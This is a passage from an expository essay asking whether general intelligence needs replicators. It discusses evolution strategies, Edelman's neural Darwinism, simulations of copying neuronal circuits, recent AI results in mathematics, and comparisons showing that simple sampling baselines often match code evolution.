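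The 30 models don't have to exist at the same time. To save memory, Qiu and colleagues altered one model in place by adding random numbers, scored it, and then subtracted the same numbers to restore it. They kept only each variant's score and the seed that regenerates its random numbers.

The theory of evolution strategies also makes them look less like a rival to gradient descent. Sarkar and colleagues proved that for very large systems, if the alterations are small enough, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient. (This is the average over all possible alterations, so the theorem doesn't remove the noise that comes from testing only 30.)

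### Mutation as noisy gradient descent

An evolution strategy is a deliberate way of estimating a slope, so its closeness to gradient descent may not be surprising. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, found a similar connection for plain mutation and selection. They considered a single neural network whose parameters all change at random in each round. If the error doesn't rise, the network keeps the change. If the error rises by an amount Δ, the network keeps the change with probability

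e^(−βΔ)

and otherwise goes back to its previous parameters. A larger β makes the selection stricter.

When the mutations are small, this amounts to gradient descent with random noise. Averaged over many runs, the network moves down the gradient with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. If the network keeps only changes that don't raise the error, it still moves down the gradient on average, at a speed that doesn't depend on the slope's steepness.

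In the taxi example, suppose that a typical mutation changes the price by a tenth of a penny and β is 1. The step size is then 0.0000005. After 100,000 mutations, the average price over many runs would rise from £1 to about £1.66, with individual runs typically 26p above or below that. Blind mutation moves the price in the same direction as gradient descent on average, but gradient descent got further in a single step.

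Whitelam and colleagues stress that "a population of individuals is not required". They mutate a single network and undo mutations that make it worse, though they sometimes keep one. This process has variation and selective retention but no replicators. When the mutations are small, its average behaviour is the same as that of gradient descent, which arguably has neither variation nor selection.

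Whitelam and colleagues exclude large mutations from the correspondence, along with more complicated methods such as those that alter a network's structure. NEAT, for example, adds nodes and connections. Systems such as AlphaEvolve, which keep many computer programs and revise their code, also make changes that no slope describes. If populations have a search advantage that a single learner can't match, it is more likely to come from methods like these than from the fine adjustment of parameters.

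## Whether brains copy patterns of activity

The human brain is the only undisputed example of a general intelligence, so the most direct way to test the replicator account is to find out whether brains copy anything. Neuroscientists and biologists have argued about this since the 1980s, starting with neural Darwinism, a theory whose name suggests that they do.

### Edelman's neural Darwinism

The biologist Gerald Edelman, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for his work on antibodies, later proposed that brains, like immune systems, work by selecting among variants they already have. *Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993) starts from two observations. The fine wiring of brains varies far more between individuals than any engineered machine could tolerate, and a newborn animal has to sort an unlabelled world into objects and events. He thought a brain that followed instructions like a computer could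 cope with neither, whereas selection needs variety to work on.

In *The theory of neural Darwinism*, a 2005 interview, Edelman put the number of connections in the cortex at a million billion. Genes cause a human embryo to grow a human brain, but he argued that the activity of the neurons soon determines the details of the wiring, so even twins end up with different connections.

This stage produces what Edelman called the primary repertoire, a varied stock of neuronal groups, each with hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Experience then strengthens some synapses (the connections between neurons) and weakens others. If one group happens to respond usefully to faces, it becomes more likely to respond the next time a face appears. The strengthened groups make up the secondary repertoire. Two-way signalling between groups in different parts of the brain, which he called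 re-entry, keeps their responses consistent with one another.

Some of his evidence came from recordings of neurons in the visual cortex of cats. When a cat saw a moving bar, neighbouring neurons fired in step about 40 times a second, and two separate objects produced two independent rhythms. These recordings support the existence of neuronal groups, but they have no bearing on whether the groups copy anything.

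### Crick's objection

Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later moved into neuroscience, disliked the theory. The Scientist's *University Briefs* reported that he told an audience in San Diego that Edelman's 1987 book made misleading claims for itself. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, quote his 1989 review, in which he found no "worthwhile analogy" between natural selection and the developing brain. Crick accepted that strengthening a connection resembles multiplying some type of immune cell, but pointed out that by that standard almost every theory of neural networks would be a theory of selection. He also thought the groups in one of Edelman's simulations changed too much for anyone to say that experience had selected them, and suggested the term "group formation" instead.

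An equation by the geneticist George Price makes this last complaint more precise. If *z* is some trait of each group and *w* is the factor by which the group's strength changes, then

w̄ × Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

The left side is the change in the average trait, multiplied by the average of *w*. The first term on the right is the part due to selection, which is large when the groups with more of the trait are the ones that gain strength. The second is the part due to changes within the groups.

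Suppose two equally strong groups recognise faces with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3. Experience multiplies the strength of the first by 1.5 and of the second by 0.5. The average accuracy, weighted by strength, rises from 0.6 to 0.75, entirely because of selection. If the second group also improves from 0.3 to 0.5, the average reaches 0.8, and the extra 0.05 comes from the second term. In the simulation Crick criticised, the groups emerged from a confused mass of connections, so the second term probably accounted for much of the change.

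Price's equation has no term for copying. Price thought it would apply even to someone choosing a radio station by turning a dial. Fernando and colleagues conclude that Edelman's theory describes selection in this general sense. But they prefer a stricter standard from the biologist John Maynard Smith, whose "units of evolution" must multiply, vary, and have heredity, meaning that they produce their own kind. Fire multiplies but has no heredity, and mules are alive but don't multiply, so neither qualifies. Neuronal groups don't multiply either, which is why Fernando and colleagues say Edelman's theory shouldn't be called Darwinism.

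Edelman had never claimed that neuronal groups multiply. He wrote that natural selection results from differential reproduction, while selection by experience results from "differential amplification" of synapses. He thought that his critics misunderstood selection and that "neural Darwinism" was a reasonable metaphor.

I think both sides are right about the mechanism and disagree mainly about what to call it. In Edelman's theory, the brain has variation and selective retention, and the strength of a group does the same job as Hoeppner's weights. If the theory were a complete account of human thought, the brain would be a general intelligence without replicators. But most of it concerns how animals learn to categorise what they perceive, which falls short of explaining where new scientific theories come from.

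### The neuronal replicator hypothesis

The computer scientist Chrisantha Fernando and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry suspect that people solve new problems through a process closer to real evolution. Their neuronal replicator hypothesis is that circuits or patterns of activity in the brain copy themselves from place to place, with occasional errors, and compete.

Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry (2008), in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, give two reasons why copying might help. When a successful group gains more neurons or synapses, the new ones have to acquire the function that the old ones already perform, and copying is the most natural way to do this. Copying also leaves the original intact, so a bad change to the copy does no lasting harm. They concede that a group could get the second benefit without copying if it could undo bad changes.

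The neuroscientist William Calvin had looked for a copying mechanism before Fernando and colleagues did. He noticed that certain neurons near the surface of the cortex send out branches that form a ring about half a millimetre away. The rings of two such neurons a millimetre apart overlap, and if the two fire together, a neuron at the overlap receives both signals and begins to fire as they do. A pattern of firing could spread across the cortex this way. But suppose that in the original place neuron A makes neuron B fire. Calvin's mechanism can produce counterparts of A and B elsewhere, but not the connection between them. Fernando and colleagues regard copying the activity without the connections as the easier half of the problem.

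*Novelty and imitation within the brain* (2021) applies the hypothesis to combinatorial problems, whose solutions combine many parts, and sorts the proposed replicators into two kinds. Combinatorial replicators copy a sequence of simple states piece by piece, much as DNA does. Holistic replicators copy one complex state, such as a whole memory, all at once. The paper places Edelman's theory halfway between ordinary hill-climbing, which improves a solution in small steps, and a full evolutionary search.

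### How one circuit could rebuild another

The 2008 simulation by Fernando and colleagues supplies the half that Calvin's mechanism lacks. Copying a circuit works like this:

1. Each neuron in an original layer has a strong connection to one counterpart in a second layer. The connections within the second layer start out weak and random.
2. Random input makes neurons in the original layer fire, one at a time, a few times a second.
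3. If A has a strong connection to B, then B fires just after A. Their counterparts, A′ and B′, fire in the same order.
4. A learning rule strengthens the connection from A′ to B′, because A′ fired first, and weakens the connection from B′ to A′.
5. After 1,000 simulated seconds, the connections in the second layer should match those in the first.

The second layer receives only the timing of the signals and has to infer the wiring that produced it. This leads to the usual mistakes of inferring causes from sequences. For example, if A makes B fire and B makes C fire, C regularly fires after A, so the copy gains a direct connection from A to C that the original lacks.

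Two-way connections can also fail if A′ and B′ take turns firing first. In the first version of the rule, a signal that arrives 10 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires adds about 0.061 to the change in a connection, while one that arrives 10 milliseconds after it fires subtracts about 0.091. Each connection therefore loses more than it gains, and both fade away.

Fernando and colleagues tried to copy 15 different circuits of three neurons. With neurons firing about five times a second, the basic method copied 2 correctly. At about once a second, which produced fewer misleading coincidences, it copied 8. They then added "observer" neurons that compare each neuron, A, with its counterpart, A′. One kind weakens whatever made A′ fire if A hasn't fired in the past 10 milliseconds. Another kind strengthens the inputs to A′ when it stays silent. With observers, the method made 7 accurate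 copies and 5 roughly accurate ones at the faster rate, and failed on 3 circuits.

Activity still spread through larger circuits and created more false sequences. In the final version, a neuron that fires mainly because of a neighbour can signal to the other layer but not to its other neighbours. Stimulating A then makes B fire but not C, so the false connection from A to C never forms.

This version copied well enough to support a simple kind of evolution. The simulation copied a circuit, added one random connection to the copy, and compared both with a target wiring the researchers had chosen. It erased the worse match and copied the better one again. A circuit of six neurons (30 possible connections) came very close to its target within 300 generations. A circuit of ten neurons (90 possible connections) also succeeded in a run of 600 generations.

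The simulation shows that neurons with suitable properties could copy a circuit, but it gives little reason to think that copying helps. It had only one parent and one offspring at a time, so a single circuit that undid its bad changes, like the paper aeroplane with its flap, would improve just as fast. Copying could also be slow, since 300 generations would take about three and a half days if each copy took 1,000 seconds, as in the tests with three neurons.

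The neurons also need unusual properties. In the simulation, one signal is enough to make the next neuron fire, whereas in the cortex one signal typically raises the chance of firing by between 0.003 and 0.2. Fernando and colleagues reply that neurons become much more responsive in some states, including parts of deep sleep. The one-to-one pairing of neurons between layers exists in places such as the cerebellum, where each incoming climbing fibre attaches to a single large cell. Some circuits in the cortex could act as the first kind of observer, but the evidence for the second kind is weaker.

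### Passing memories between networks

Copying patterns of activity could be much faster than rebuilding circuits. In *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* (2017), Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues simulate such copying with attractor networks, which can restore a complete memory from a damaged version.

A very small attractor network might have five neurons, each either firing (+1) or silent (−1). To store the pattern +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, the network sets the connection between each pair of neurons to the product of their two values, divided by five. If the network then starts with only the first neuron wrong, the other four together send it a signal of +0.8, so it switches to +1. The second neuron receives one wrong signal and three correct ones, which add up to +0.4, so it stays at +1. The remaining three neurons also keep their values, and the network settles on the stored pattern. Szilágyi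 and colleagues use a more elaborate rule that lets each network store many patterns and gradually replace old ones with new ones.

Their system repeats this cycle:

1. Each network receives a slightly altered version of the same pattern.
2. It settles on an output, usually a pattern it has stored that resembles the input.
3. The system scores all the outputs and picks the best.
4. Some of the networks learn the best pattern, again with small errors, and lose older memories to make room.
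5. Altered versions of the best pattern become the next inputs.

New patterns arise when a pattern is recalled or transmitted with errors, or when a network settles on a blend of several stored patterns. A pattern's score determines whether other networks learn it, so these patterns are replicators in Dawkins's full sense, unlike the altered models in an evolution strategy.

The simplest task was to match a target pattern of 200 neurons, and the score was the proportion of neurons that matched. Without learning, the system found the best pattern it already had but couldn't reach a target that no network had stored, whereas with learning it reached the target starting from random memories. It worked fastest when about one neuron in 200 changed each time a pattern went back to the networks as input. Retraining more networks in each round also helped, though each additional network helped less.

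The only baseline in this experiment was a simplified version of the same system, in which each network always returned its closest stored pattern with a little noise, and it behaved much like the full version. Szilágyi and colleagues acknowledge that a plain hill-climber might be faster on such a task. A single learner could switch each neuron once, keep the switches that raised the score, and finish in 200 trials.

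In a second task, the target alternated between two opposite patterns every 2,000 generations. After 12,000 generations, the researchers turned learning off and restarted the networks from random patterns each time the target changed. The system still produced the right target immediately, because some networks had stored it. This shows that a long memory is useful, but a single learner could also have one.

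The hardest task used patterns of 100 neurons, divided into ten blocks of ten. It had many good but suboptimal solutions where a search could get stuck. A hundred groups of ten networks, with 100,000 neurons in all, found the best of about 10^30 possible patterns in roughly 10,000 steps. Groups occasionally exchanged patterns, so one group's solution to a block could be combined with another group's solution to a different block.

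The problem was easier than a search through 10^30 possibilities, because the blocks contributed to the score independently and each could take only 1,024 forms. A single learner given the blocks' locations could try every form of each in turn and finish in at most 10,240 trials. The networks didn't have that information, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Hill-climbers do tend to get stuck on problems of this type, and recombination is a sensible remedy. As with the maze, the experiment lacks a comparison with a single learner that has a good memory but, like the networks, no information about the blocks.

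Szilágyi and colleagues say it is unrealistic that every neuron in their networks connects to every other. They estimate that a brain could manage several dozen generations a minute if synapses changed within seconds. At 40 a minute, 10,000 generations would take about four hours, which is far too slow for most everyday thinking, though perhaps not for a problem that someone sleeps on.

### What recordings from brains show

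All of these results about copying come from simulations, though recordings from living brains support some of the components. Experimenters have used light to imprint groups of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and later recall them, as the attractor model requires. In one kind of motor learning, a memory that adjusts an eye reflex forms in the cerebellar cortex and later moves to another part of the brain. Neuroscientists did not understand how it moves when Fernando and colleagues discussed it in 2008.

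Some theories of human memory also involve something like copying. According to multiple trace theory, the hippocampus makes a new trace of an event every time a person recalls it, and the new trace may differ from the old one. Szilágyi and colleagues add that neuroscientists routinely describe information as passing from short-term to long-term memory, or from specialised areas of the cortex to working memory. But none of these is an observation of patterns that copy themselves over many rounds and pass on their errors.

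No such observation supported the hypothesis when it was proposed. In 2015, De Vladar and Szathmáry still reported no experimental verification in *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*.

In his 2025 preprint *Natural Evolution at the Level of the Individual Mind*, which compares memory with inheritance, Arturo Tozzi applies a version of the replicator equation to ideas, adding terms for mutation, outside information, forgetting and chance. Like Hoeppner's weights, the ideas' shares in this equation don't require copies. The mutation term only moves shares between ideas already in the equation, so it doesn't explain how a person thinks of something new. Tozzi presents all this as a hypothesis, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

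### How to tell copying from reactivation

A brain copies a pattern of activity only if a second set of neurons gains a lasting ability to produce it. If the same neurons produce the pattern on two different days, the brain has used one memory twice. The ability has to last because otherwise every signal that passed from one area to another would count as a copy. To test for copying, an experimenter could silence the first set of neurons and give the second set part of the pattern. If the second set could complete the pattern by itself, the brain would have stored two versions.

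Neither set might have copied the other, because both could have learned from the same experience. If the mechanism in the 2008 simulation received its input from the senses instead of another circuit, the same rule would reconstruct the causes of events in the outside world, and two circuits that learned about the same events would become similar.

To solve this problem, researchers could imprint the first set of neurons, with the technique used in mice, with a random group of cells that no natural experience would link, then see whether a matching group formed elsewhere. The pattern has to be fairly large, because a small one could easily match by coincidence. Three neurons have six possible connections, so if each is either present or absent, there are only 64 possible wirings. Ten neurons have about 10^27 possible wirings.

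Even this would show only that the brain makes backups. For the patterns to be replicators in an evolving population, the copies would have to produce further copies and pass on their errors. Researchers could test this by altering a copy and checking whether the next copy inherited the alteration. They would also need to find that patterns which solved a problem spread to more places than patterns which didn't. Fernando and colleagues suggested places to start looking, including the connections between the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex.

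Experiments of this kind are practical in mice but rarely in people, which makes Hackethal's idea pool hard to test. He thinks self-copying ideas separate people from animals, so he would expect a search in mice to find no replicators. If researchers did find patterns copying and competing in mice, that would support Fernando and Szathmáry's hypothesis and weaken Hackethal's account of what makes people different.

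### What either result would mean for machines

Finding replicators in the human brain would not show that every intelligence needs them. To show even that people need them, researchers would have to block the copying and find that people could no longer solve unfamiliar problems.

The brain may also have reasons to copy that computers don't share. It stores much of what it knows in the connections between particular neurons, so one region may have to rebuild another region's solution to work on it, whereas many processors in a computer can read a single stored solution. The brain's parts are also slow and work in parallel, so copying may save time, as it did for the hundred people who worked on a puzzle and copied the leader every evening.

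Finding that the human brain has no replicators would refute the claim that general intelligence is impossible without them. It would also greatly weaken the claim that it is impractical without them, since the brain works with limited time and materials.

However, it would be very hard to show that brains contain no replicators. A search that found no copied circuits might have missed copied patterns of activity. It might also have missed replicators at a different scale. The neuroscientist Paul Adams, for example, has proposed that single synapses are the replicators. The most convincing negative result would be a complete account of how somebody arrives at a new idea, in which no step makes a copy that competes with others. Anyone who had that account would also know a good deal about how to build an AGI.

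## What AI systems show about the need for replicators

AI systems are easier to test than brains, because a developer can remove one mechanism and rerun the system. The most capable systems learn mainly by gradient descent and, as far as their developers have disclosed, contain no population of competing ideas. If one of them is a general intelligence, it is a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires replicators. Other systems keep a population of programs that a language model rewrites, and researchers have begun to measure how much the population helps.

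### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about how they train their best models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its flagship model, OpenAI attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then makes successful answers more likely, and alignment means getting the model to behave as its developers intend. Each stage normally uses gradient descent, which overwrites a single set of parameters.

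Those labels leave open what the training data contained, how many versions OpenAI trained and abandoned, and whether any stage used an evolutionary method. If engineers picked the best of several trained versions, that selection would be part of the development process, not the model's thinking. Still, the belief that the leading models contain no replicators is based on standard practice in the field rather than on a full account from any developer.

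### New results in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for new knowledge because people can check a proof even when it is new to everyone. But they can easily mistake an old result for a new one. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, didn't know about.

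Bloom later helped design a test that an AI system can't pass by searching the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. The system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to the research organisation Epoch AI's page for the test, also titled *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the system gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and an offline library of papers. All 68 conjectures were open in August 2026, and the training data of every model tested ended by June, so no model could have learned a proof in training.

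GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* adds that, according to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. This would matter for the dispute because one agent with one prompt is very different from a population. But the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until other people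 can run the model.

The results have not been fully checked. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. Engadget wrote that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes checking 11 of the preprints with a proof-checking program he helped develop and finding mistakes in each. Some mistakes are easy to repair, so these findings don't show that the theorems are false.

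A more famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. This 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified a day later that both the statement and the proof were correct.

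Sutherland, who had been cautious about OpenAI's claims, published his own successful check of this proof. A Chinese-language report from unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), describes his results and notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

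It is hard to say how much credit Claude deserves for this proof. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said he had steered the research towards a promising approach, and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions one contribution he attributes to Claude, the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts. He also admitted that he knew only part of the mathematics involved. So he supplied some of the direction, but he doesn't seem to have dictated the argument.

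### Groups of agents

In August 2026 a Claude model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but proved a weaker result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann conjectured they all do, and the model raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model first tried 650 ideas without success, then coordinated about 60 subagents, separate runs that each take on part of a task.

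Trying and dropping 650 ideas fits Popper's account of conjecture and criticism well, but a system can do that without copying any of them. The sixty subagents would be active replicators only if those with better ideas left more agents like themselves. Using sixty copies of the same model to do the work wouldn't meet that condition, although it may make the subagents seem more like replicators.

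Liu describes Danus, a group of agents whose organisation fits Hoeppner's view better than Hackethal's. The agents share a network of verified facts, and any of them can build on what another has established. Danus, which used GPT-5.5, took about five days to solve a combinatorics problem that GPT-5.5 Pro had failed to solve alone. A successor, Pharos, took 20 hours to find a new proof of a known result in algebraic geometry, which GPT-6 Astra had failed to do even with expert guidance. Liu worked on these systems and acknowledges that his notes are biased towards his own research, and the groups may simply have had more computing time. But the shared network is a clear case of selective retention, since facts must pass a check to be added, and every agent can use the same entry.

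### Where the knowledge came from

Followers of Deutsch can accept all these proofs and still deny that the systems created any knowledge, as they do with AlphaGo. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, recorded before any of these results, Patel asked him about a program that makes a fortune on the stock market. Deutsch replied that the value would lie in the programmer's idea of how to look for profitable trades, much as the value of the paperclip came from its inventor's idea. On this view, performance can't show whether a system created knowledge, because the knowledge behind it may have come from the people who designed the system or wrote its training data.

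People can check some versions of this reply. The simplest is that the answer was already in the training data, as it was in the Weil episode. Epoch AI's conditions exclude that. Another is that the system drew on other people's unpublished ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, accused OpenAI of using their work in a result about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI denies this. Outsiders can't resolve a dispute like that without seeing the training data and the records of the run.

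The remaining claim is that the training data contained the ingredients of the new proofs. It surely did, but much the same literature was available to the mathematicians who had failed to solve Bloom's problems. If one of them had combined the same ingredients into the same proof, Deutsch would presumably have called it creative. He needs an independent reason to treat the AI's proof differently.

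Defenders of the reply should also specify in advance what would count against it. Researchers could, for instance, train a model only on text written before 1850 and see whether it arrives at natural selection when asked why living things suit their surroundings. They would then have to search the text carefully for the idea, because Patrick Matthew published a version of it in 1831 in a book about timber for ships. The question would also have to avoid hints, since whoever wrote it would know the answer. If the model succeeded and the idea was nowhere in the text, it would be hard to give the programmers or the people who wrote the text more credit for the discovery than we give Darwin's books and teachers for his.

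Deutsch suggested a test in the interview, perhaps without meaning to, when he said that nothing less than an AGI could have come up with the smartphone at a time when most people thought it wouldn't work. If a system trained by gradient descent noticed an unmet need and invented something to meet it, he would have to either call it an AGI or give up the claim. The mathematical results don't meet this test, because people chose the problems and much of the criticism came from Lean. The result about the zeros comes a little closer, since Anthropic describes it as an unintended byproduct of asking the model to prove the whole hypothesis.

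Deutsch also cares about explanation, and a correct proof may not explain much. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that 17 million lines are too many for any human to digest. According to the Information Age article, a senior colleague of the writer tried to read one of OpenAI's papers and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Other results have been more enlightening. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, using a construction from a distant part of number theory. Nine mathematicians then checked and explained the construction. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers judged that the result met the standard of the strongest journals.

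Whether these results refute the claim that AGI strictly requires replicators depends on the definition of AGI. If these models are already general, as Agüera y Arcas thinks, they are a counterexample, provided that they really contain no replicators. Someone who defines an AGI as a universal creator of explanations can say that nobody has built one yet. But even on that definition, the results show that replicators are not needed for many achievements that people might have thought required them.

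A defender could still look for replicators in the text that a model writes as it works. A promising lemma may reappear dozens of times in that text while a poor one appears once, so a lemma's merits affect how often the model copies it. Researchers could test whether this copying helps the model by making it refer to each idea by number after the idea's first appearance. If the model did just as well, the repetitions would have been only a way of using one stored idea.

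### AlphaEvolve and other evolving programs

Some AI systems contain replicators by design. FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, evolve computer programs with the help of a language model. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits FunSearch with new record constructions in combinatorics and better rules for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve later improved methods for multiplying matrices of complex numbers and raised the known lower bound for a kissing number, the greatest number of spheres that can touch another of the same size.

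One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A system of this type would tackle it roughly as follows:

1. Store a collection of programs that produce arrangements of circles, each with its score.
2. Pick one or more as parents, favouring high scores but also variety.
3. Show them to a language model and ask it to write a better program.
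4. Run the new program, check that no circles overlap, and add up the radii.
5. Add the program to the collection, discard weak ones, and repeat.

Programs with high scores become parents more often, and their offspring keep much of their code. The programs are therefore active replicators that are copied inexactly, unlike the altered models in an evolution strategy.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which Clune helped to design, applies such a loop to the code of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software. The loop changes the agent's code but not the language model. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it propose a change to its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it still works. Less successful agents stay available as parents because changing one of them may later produce a better agent. Since the agent rewrites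 its own code, becoming better at programming can help it make the next improvement.

These systems' successes don't show that the population was responsible. A language model that makes thousands of attempts, with a program to pick the best, might have found the same things. To find out, researchers have to remove the population and run what remains with the same amount of computation.

### Comparisons at equal cost

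Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared code evolution with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used a similar system, ShinkaEvolve. All three methods had a budget of $20 per problem. Random sampling repeatedly asks the language model for a program from scratch and keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a few of its earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without crashing.

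Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling on six. Here are five of them, with higher scores better in each:

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
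| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Circle packing | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

AlphaEvolve itself had reached 593 for the kissing number, far above all three, but with an unknown and probably much larger budget.

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and single runs can mislead. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on which the evolutionary method that looked worst after one run was the best after forty. The same IBM team then produced the most careful comparison so far, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026). They replayed 600 runs, covering three evolutionary methods and five tasks, and counted tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes.

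Most earlier studies counted proposed programs rather than tokens, which favours evolution. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to improve and some of the archive, while an independent attempt needs only a description of the task. Each evolutionary proposal therefore used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, against 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent attempt. A budget of 30 million tokens is enough for about 1,100 evolutionary proposals at 27,000 tokens each, or 6,000 independent attempts at 5,000 each.

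The table gives evolution's advantage over random sampling before and after this correction. The ranges cover the three methods.

| Task | Cost of one proposal, in independent attempts | Advantage at equal proposals | Advantage at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 6.0 | 31–33% | 23–28% |
| Planning data transfers | 5.8 | 2–6% | −1–5% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 2–4% | 1–4% |
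| Scheduling transactions | 7.2 | 3–4% | 2–4% |
| Scheduling AI models | 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

Oved and colleagues warn that their comparison favours sampling. They had to stop when they ran out of independent attempts, while evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly levelled off. Evolution's advantages would probably be greater at larger budgets.

Evolution also did better than prompting alone in one study of a practical problem. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) had a language model write programs that divide up the capacity of a mobile phone network. With 64 proposals per run, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. The study gave both methods the same number of proposals, but matching them by tokens would have given prompting alone more attempts. Those extra attempts might not have helped much, since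 its scores had nearly stopped rising.

### One survivor instead of a population

Random sampling removes both the population and the ability to build on earlier work. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) removes only the population. Its method keeps the best program so far and has a language model generate 64 or 512 edits of it. The best edit replaces the current program if it scores at least as well. The method keeps no archive of other programs and doesn't combine parents.

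After 14 rounds of 512 edits each, a total of 7,168 attempts in less than five hours, the method packed 26 circles better than AlphaEvolve had. It also narrowly beat AlphaEvolve on a second problem but fell short on a third, about sums and differences of sets. For comparison, Beck and colleagues used the same number of attempts to edit only the original program. Building on the best program so far worked better on circle packing and the second problem, and made no significant difference on the third. They also tried keeping the programs varied and combining them, and found both unnecessary.

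This method still involves copying in the loosest sense, because each edit repeats much of the current program, and a winning program becomes the source of the next few hundred edits. The process resembles Nanay's example, in which only the tallest animal survives each round. But a computer could make and test the edits one at a time, storing only the current program, the best edit so far and the one being tested. The method therefore needs a memory of what worked, but not a population of rivals that breed in proportion to their success.

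The Heilbronn problem is a useful check on this because evolution had its largest advantage there. The task is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Gideoni and colleagues' sequential sampling scored 0.0365 on their version of the problem, level with AlphaEvolve and ahead of ShinkaEvolve, even though it didn't use scores to choose which earlier programs to show the model. Random sampling, which showed the model no earlier programs, did worst. This suggests that the advantage on Heilbronn comes mainly from building on earlier programs rather than from breeding the best ones more, though more runs are needed to be confident.

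Some of a population's work is also wasted. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined the records of 121 runs and found that about 30 per cent of the lines of code the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. Most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. On mathematical problems, taking one program from the middle of a run and tuning its numerical settings often did as well as finishing the run.

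These findings bear on the claim that general intelligence is impractical without replicators. So far, keeping a population has more often than not brought little or no gain, and even a large gain would show only that replicators are useful. But none of these tasks comes close to general intelligence, and a population might still be worth keeping on problems where a single lineage gets stuck.

### What the language model and the scorer contribute

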